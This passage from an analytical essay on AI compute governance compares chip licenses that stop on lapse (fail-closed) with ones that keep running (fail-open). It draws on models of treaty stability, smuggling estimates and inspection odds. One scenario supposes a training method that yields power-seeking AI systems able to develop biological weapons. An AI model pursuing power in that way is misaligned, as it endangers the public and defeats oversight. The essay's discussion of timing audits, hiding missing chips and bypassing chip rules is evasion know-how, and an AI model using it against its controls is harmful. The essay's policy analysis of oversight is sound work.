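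If the designer switches to fail-open, the saboteurs lose interest, but three owners deliberately let their licenses lapse to run forbidden work. The chips should now stop in five of 103 lapses, so q is about 5% and fail-closed is again the better choice under the formula.

The designer can avoid this circularity by comparing the total cost of each default, including the cost of the attacks it attracts. With the invented numbers used here, fail-closed chips would stop wrongly 298 times, at a cost of $894 million, while fail-open chips would miss five needed stops, at a cost of $1.5 billion. Fail-closed is cheaper in this case, but if the saboteurs chose moments when a stop cost twice as much, its total would also rise to about $1.5 billion. Real estimates would require a forecast of how attackers would respond to a system that nobody has built.

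### Enforcement without stopping chips

If chips keep running after a lapse, someone has to find out what they are doing and persuade or force the owner to stop. The better this works, the weaker the case for stopping chips automatically, because H includes only the harm that other enforcement would miss. If other enforcement prevented 90% of the harm in the $300 billion example, H would fall to $30 billion and the break-even q would rise from 1% to 9%.

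*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud providers' records, rough monitoring of power use and physical inspections are ready now. Off-switches built into the hardware and tamper-resistant reports from the chips still need research and development. Those reports would be the most useful evidence in a fail-open system.

Software can also recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that were right 95% of the time, but only where the owner was not trying to fool them. At that rate, they would misjudge about 50 of every 1,000 clusters. Under a fail-open rule, a false alarm leads to a phone call or a visit instead of a shutdown, so investigators can tolerate quite a lot of them.

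Inspections work poorly if owners know when to expect them. The Chip Security Act would allow several kinds of checks, including on-site audits, but Rehman points out that it describes the audits only as "periodic". Audits at regular intervals would let owners move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. In the earlier example, a data center with 100,000 chips needed 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations. An owner who expected quarterly visits could fit the whole run between two of them. Visits at random times, averaging four a year, would have a 27% chance of catching the run in progress. The chance would rise to 61% if random visits averaged one a month, and to 98% if they averaged one a week.

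Fail-closed chips would still need inspectors. CNAS expected its own fail-closed design to require a record of who owns each chip and some inspections for tampering.

Once investigators find a violation, a government can fine the company responsible, prosecute its managers or cut off its supply of new chips. If another government is responsible, the main threat is retaliation. Under an agreement to limit AI, the most direct way to retaliate is to abandon the limits too.

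Gan's model shows how likely detection must be for this threat to deter a breach. In its main example, two powers pause AI development, and each values the continued pause at 2.5, an undetected breach of its own at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If the other side has a probability d of detecting a breach in time and restarting its own program, a breach is worth 1.0d + 3.2(1 − d) on average. That equals 2.5 when d is about 32%, so at any higher probability a breach is worth less than the pause. But at 32%, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

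The threat to restart must also be believable. In the example, a power that catches its rival cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by staying paused, so it restarts. This assumes a 40% chance that the race ends in catastrophe. If that chance rose above about 53% and nothing else changed, the power would do better to stay paused. Its rival could then cheat without fear of retaliation, so a fail-open agreement that relies on this threat could fail when a race is most dangerous.

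Monitors must also detect cheating sooner the longer the pause lasts, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A follower that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but one that starts two years later needs only 5.7 months. In Gan's example, the powers can sustain the pause for about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

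### A model of two rival blocs

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement between rivals. In a verification-only agreement, chips report what they do, but nothing stops them from breaking the limits. In a ruleset agreement, the chips enforce the limits themselves.

Their model has two blocs and sets the value of the existing balance of power at 1. If one bloc secretly breaks the agreement, the other eventually notices and abandons it too, and a race begins. U is the value of winning that race, P is the chance that it ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe. Cheating is therefore worth U × (1 − P) × w on average, and both blocs keep the agreement if

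U × (1 − P) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times the existing balance and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. The agreement is then stable if w is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. A bloc would need odds of about three to one before cheating made sense. (The main text of their report says "≥1.5 times", but the calculation needs "at most", since a bigger prize makes cheating more attractive.)

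| Value of winning (U) | Chance of catastrophe (P) | The agreement is stable if the first cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

If U is 1.5 and P is above one third, cheating never pays, whatever the odds of winning.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable, provided that it addresses the risks while everyone complies. This is because a bloc that catches its rival cheating can redirect its own unrestricted chips at once, so the cheater gains only a short lead and w stays fairly close to 50%. Under a ruleset, a bloc that has spent years secretly learning to bypass the restrictions could start immediately, while its rival would still have to work out how to unlock its own chips.

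By Gan's numbers, the pause holds only if the side that discovers a breach has at least 6.9 months to respond. A cheating follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start, so a leader that took more than about five months to unlock its chips would have too little time left.

There are two reasons to doubt the conclusion. First, when a verification-only agreement collapses, both sides have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the race that follows could be unusually fast and dangerous. Aarne and Petrie reply that this prospect might discourage cheating. But that assumes the other side would retaliate, and in Gan's model it has no reason to if the race would be dangerous enough. Second, treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes agreements look more stable than they are. If losing to a rival were worth half as much as the existing balance, the 74% threshold would fall to 61%.

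Aarne and Petrie allow one exception. If a state could cause catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage by briefly breaking the rules, retaliation would come too late, and only rules enforced on the chip would help. With nearly real-time verification, the state would have to succeed within perhaps a few hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. This has since become somewhat more plausible, because a state that secretly discovered something more serious than the cryptographic weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 might be able to use it that quickly.

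### Missing chips

Verification works only on chips that someone can find, so a government could cheat with chips it reported missing. Aarne and Petrie point out that this excuse is plausible only if chips do sometimes go missing, so better tracking makes the excuse harder to use.

Suppose a country has two million AI chips and normally loses track of 1% of them. The 20,000 missing chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 145 days. If the usual loss were 0.1%, the 2,000 missing chips would need about four years.

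If rivals suspect a government of hiding chips, it could rebuild their confidence by denying licenses to the missing chips, but only if those chips are fail-closed.

The rivals would still need a reason to believe that the government had stopped licensing the missing chips. If the government could license its own chips alone, it could sign new licenses in secret. If each license also needed a rival's signature, the rival would know that it hadn't signed any for the missing chips, but it could also halt the country's remaining chips by refusing to sign their licenses.

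### Smuggled chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nobody has published a full count, but *This Chip will Self-Destruct* (Kellerman) cites a median estimate of about 140,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. If each ran at the H100 rate used earlier, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

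The case for stopping is strongest for smuggled chips, because a smuggler won't deliver reports or admit inspectors, and no court can reach the chips. Slow expiry is also acceptable, because a smuggled chip's value comes from years of future use. A 90-day license would let it run for about 5% of a five-year life, while keeping honest customers' chips running through all but long outages.

The best argument for letting the chips run is that the default applies to every exported chip, and most belong to honest customers. Suppose 1% of the licensed chips abroad are smuggled, and an outage stops every licensed chip. At $2 an hour, each honest owner loses $48 a day per chip. Stopping would have to avert about $4,750 of harm a day for each smuggled chip to offset the losses on the 99 chips owned by honest customers.

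Expiry also does nothing until the approvers learn which chips to refuse. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how Megaspeed, a company at the center of the smuggling allegations, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips from suppliers who needed no export license because it was based in Singapore on paper. A regulator who trusted the same paperwork would have kept renewing the chips' operating licenses. Requiring a location report with each renewal, an option in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would give the regulator a better chance of noticing smuggling.

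US policy currently relies on controlling sales and tracking chips. Rules issued on November 16, 2026, require export licenses for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to McGuire. These rules can block future shipments but can't switch off chips that have already arrived. Even supporters of tougher tracking may not want that power. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes the bill as a ban on kill switches, though the clause it quotes doesn't go that far.

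### A treaty between rivals

States that sign an AI treaty have no higher authority to enforce it. Supporters of fail-closed chips, which stop when their licenses expire, can argue that expiry prevents a government from abandoning the limits overnight and also shuts down missing chips. They can add that retaliation is a poor safeguard if both sides would regret carrying it out.

Supporters of fail-open chips can cite the two-bloc model, in which the treaty is safer if each side can respond quickly to cheating. A lapse that stopped only the honest side's chips would keep that side from responding. Ansari also expects many states to refuse to let a foreign government disable their chips, and a fail-closed treaty that nobody signs would avert no harm. Designs that spread this power among several countries remain undeveloped, and Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open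 question for joint control of training runs.

The choice depends mainly on how long a decisive violation would take. If it would take months, verification leaves time to respond, and fail-open chips do better in the two-bloc model. If it would take hours, even a fail-closed license would help only if it had already expired or the chip enforced the forbidden limit directly.

Long licenses are a possible compromise. With 90-day licenses renewed monthly, missing chips would stop within three months, and declared chips would keep running through any outage of up to 60 days. If a rival refused to sign, the other side would have at least 60 days to negotiate or prepare before its chips stopped. Long licenses would therefore reduce the risk of coercion but not remove it.

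### A sudden discovery

In Petrie's example, a leading AI company finds that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can develop biological weapons. Other developers might be using the same method on thousands of chips at the time.

With fail-closed chips, the approvers could halt that work even if some developers refused to believe the finding. Disbelief is likely because rivals may see an unverifiable warning as a trick to slow them down. Aarne and Petrie make this point and suggest that chips could produce verifiable records of what happened. If licenses needed every approver's signature, one convinced approver could stop the work while the others studied the evidence. With fail-open chips, the doubters would have to cooperate before the work could be stopped.

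The case for fail-open is first that the approvers are present and can send warnings and stop orders at once. Owners who fear the same accident have good reason to obey. If the licenses were new, their expiry might add no protection for weeks.

Stopping every chip could also slow safety research. In Gan's model, a year of safety research during a pause cuts later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Gan assumes that half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated computing, so with the chips off, a year of research would cut the danger only to about 60%. A rule that blocked only the dangerous method would avoid this loss, if the chip could recognize that method.

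A missing signature is also much more likely to be a deliberate refusal in the week after a credible warning than in the week before, but a chip with a fixed default can't account for this. Approvers can compensate by issuing shorter licenses as soon as they become worried. This works best if they already renew licenses often, because any long licenses they have issued will remain valid until they expire.

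### Hospitals and power grids

Stopping chips that run essential services can cause harm that their rent doesn't reflect. The 200 chips behind a hospital service might rent for about $9,600 a day, but a delayed diagnosis could kill someone. The same chips would need about 40 years to perform 10^26 operations, so they pose little risk of completing a forbidden training run. With a high C and a low H, the formula favors letting them run. Letting them run also denies attackers an indirect way to shut down a hospital. O'Gara and colleagues warn that successful attacks on AI in essential services could cause serious harm and disruption.

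The argument for stopping is that the chips may be running something other than what the owner intended. If attackers had taken over the software that helps balance a power grid, every extra hour of operation could make a blackout more likely. An owner could also escape the license by labeling a large training cluster as essential. A missing license is weak evidence of either problem, though. Software can run with a valid license after attackers have taken control of it, and the people at the site are better placed to notice and shut the chips down.

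Fail-open therefore has the stronger case for small, clearly identified services. A grid operator with thousands of connected chips is harder to judge, because the same chips could do a substantial amount of forbidden work. If the operator's staff can take over by hand within minutes, a wrongful stop does far less harm, so approvers could reasonably require a tested manual backup whether the chips are fail-open or fail-closed.
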